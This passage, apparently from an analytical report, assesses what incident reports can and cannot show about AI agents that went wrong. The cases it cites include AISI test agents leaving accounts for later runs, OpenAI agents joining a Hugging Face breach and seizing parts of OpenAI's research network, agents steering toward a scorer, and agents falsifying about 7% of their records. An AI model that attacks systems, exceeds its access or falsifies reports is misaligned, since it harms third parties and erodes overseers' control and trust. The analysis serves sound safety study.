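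The sceptical reading has a limited effect on the perception argument, because none of its four premises is about where an AI's goal comes from. A sceptic could use the reading to argue that the threat comes from people who use AI carelessly, but that would be a new argument that assumes the AI can find the people it harms.

### What incident reports can't show

Incident reports are poor evidence of how often such incidents happen. AISI's figure of ten runs in 122, or about 8%, comes from a hard hacking test with the filters off, so it is weak evidence about an agent that books flights. The runs also weren't independent. One agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents used, so some of the ten runs may have gone wrong because an earlier one had. There is no comparable percentage for agents like MJ Rathbun. One published attack could be the only one among a million agents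 or one of many that attracted no attention.

People also have to notice an incident before they can report it. AISI's general security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers, and the institute is now checking its past tests for similar behaviour it may have missed. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the Hugging Face breach until 20 July, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face announced it.

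The causes are equally hard to separate. In the simulated blackmail tests, researchers could change one instruction and rerun everything else, but an incident happens once, with many causes present together. To find out how much the missing filters mattered at OpenAI, somebody would have to repeat the July runs in a sealed copy of the same environment with the filters on. METR thinks the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but it didn't investigate this. Even if the filters had blocked those actions, that wouldn't show that the agents had stopped steering towards them.

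The evidence about motives has weaknesses. METR's team had about 1,300 records of agents' actions and written reasoning, most of them far too long for a person to read. The team relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise them, even though agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack. The model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and the team couldn't rule out that it had misled them. About 7% of the records contained entries that the agents had falsified, though all the examples the team found were small tests. OpenAI could remove confidential information before publication, but METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where marked. METR writes that the attack "seemed" to be mainly about the scorer, which is about as confident as this evidence allows.

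The three cases don't establish what a more capable system would do. Some of the behaviour came from errors that a better model might avoid. The agent in AISI's test attacked a project unrelated to its task, and the agents at OpenAI treated a nonexistent check as a risk. A more capable agent might also solve a hard task honestly and have no reason to look for people to deceive. But greater ability wouldn't have helped with tasks that had no legitimate solution, and more convincing messages might have got an agent's code past the maintainers.

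Agents running on a different internal OpenAI model from those behind the Hugging Face attack showed similar behaviour. On 19 July, they gained control of parts of OpenAI's own research network. They used material that the earlier agents had left behind, so it is unclear whether they would have done the same without it. METR's investigation did not cover how training produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances.
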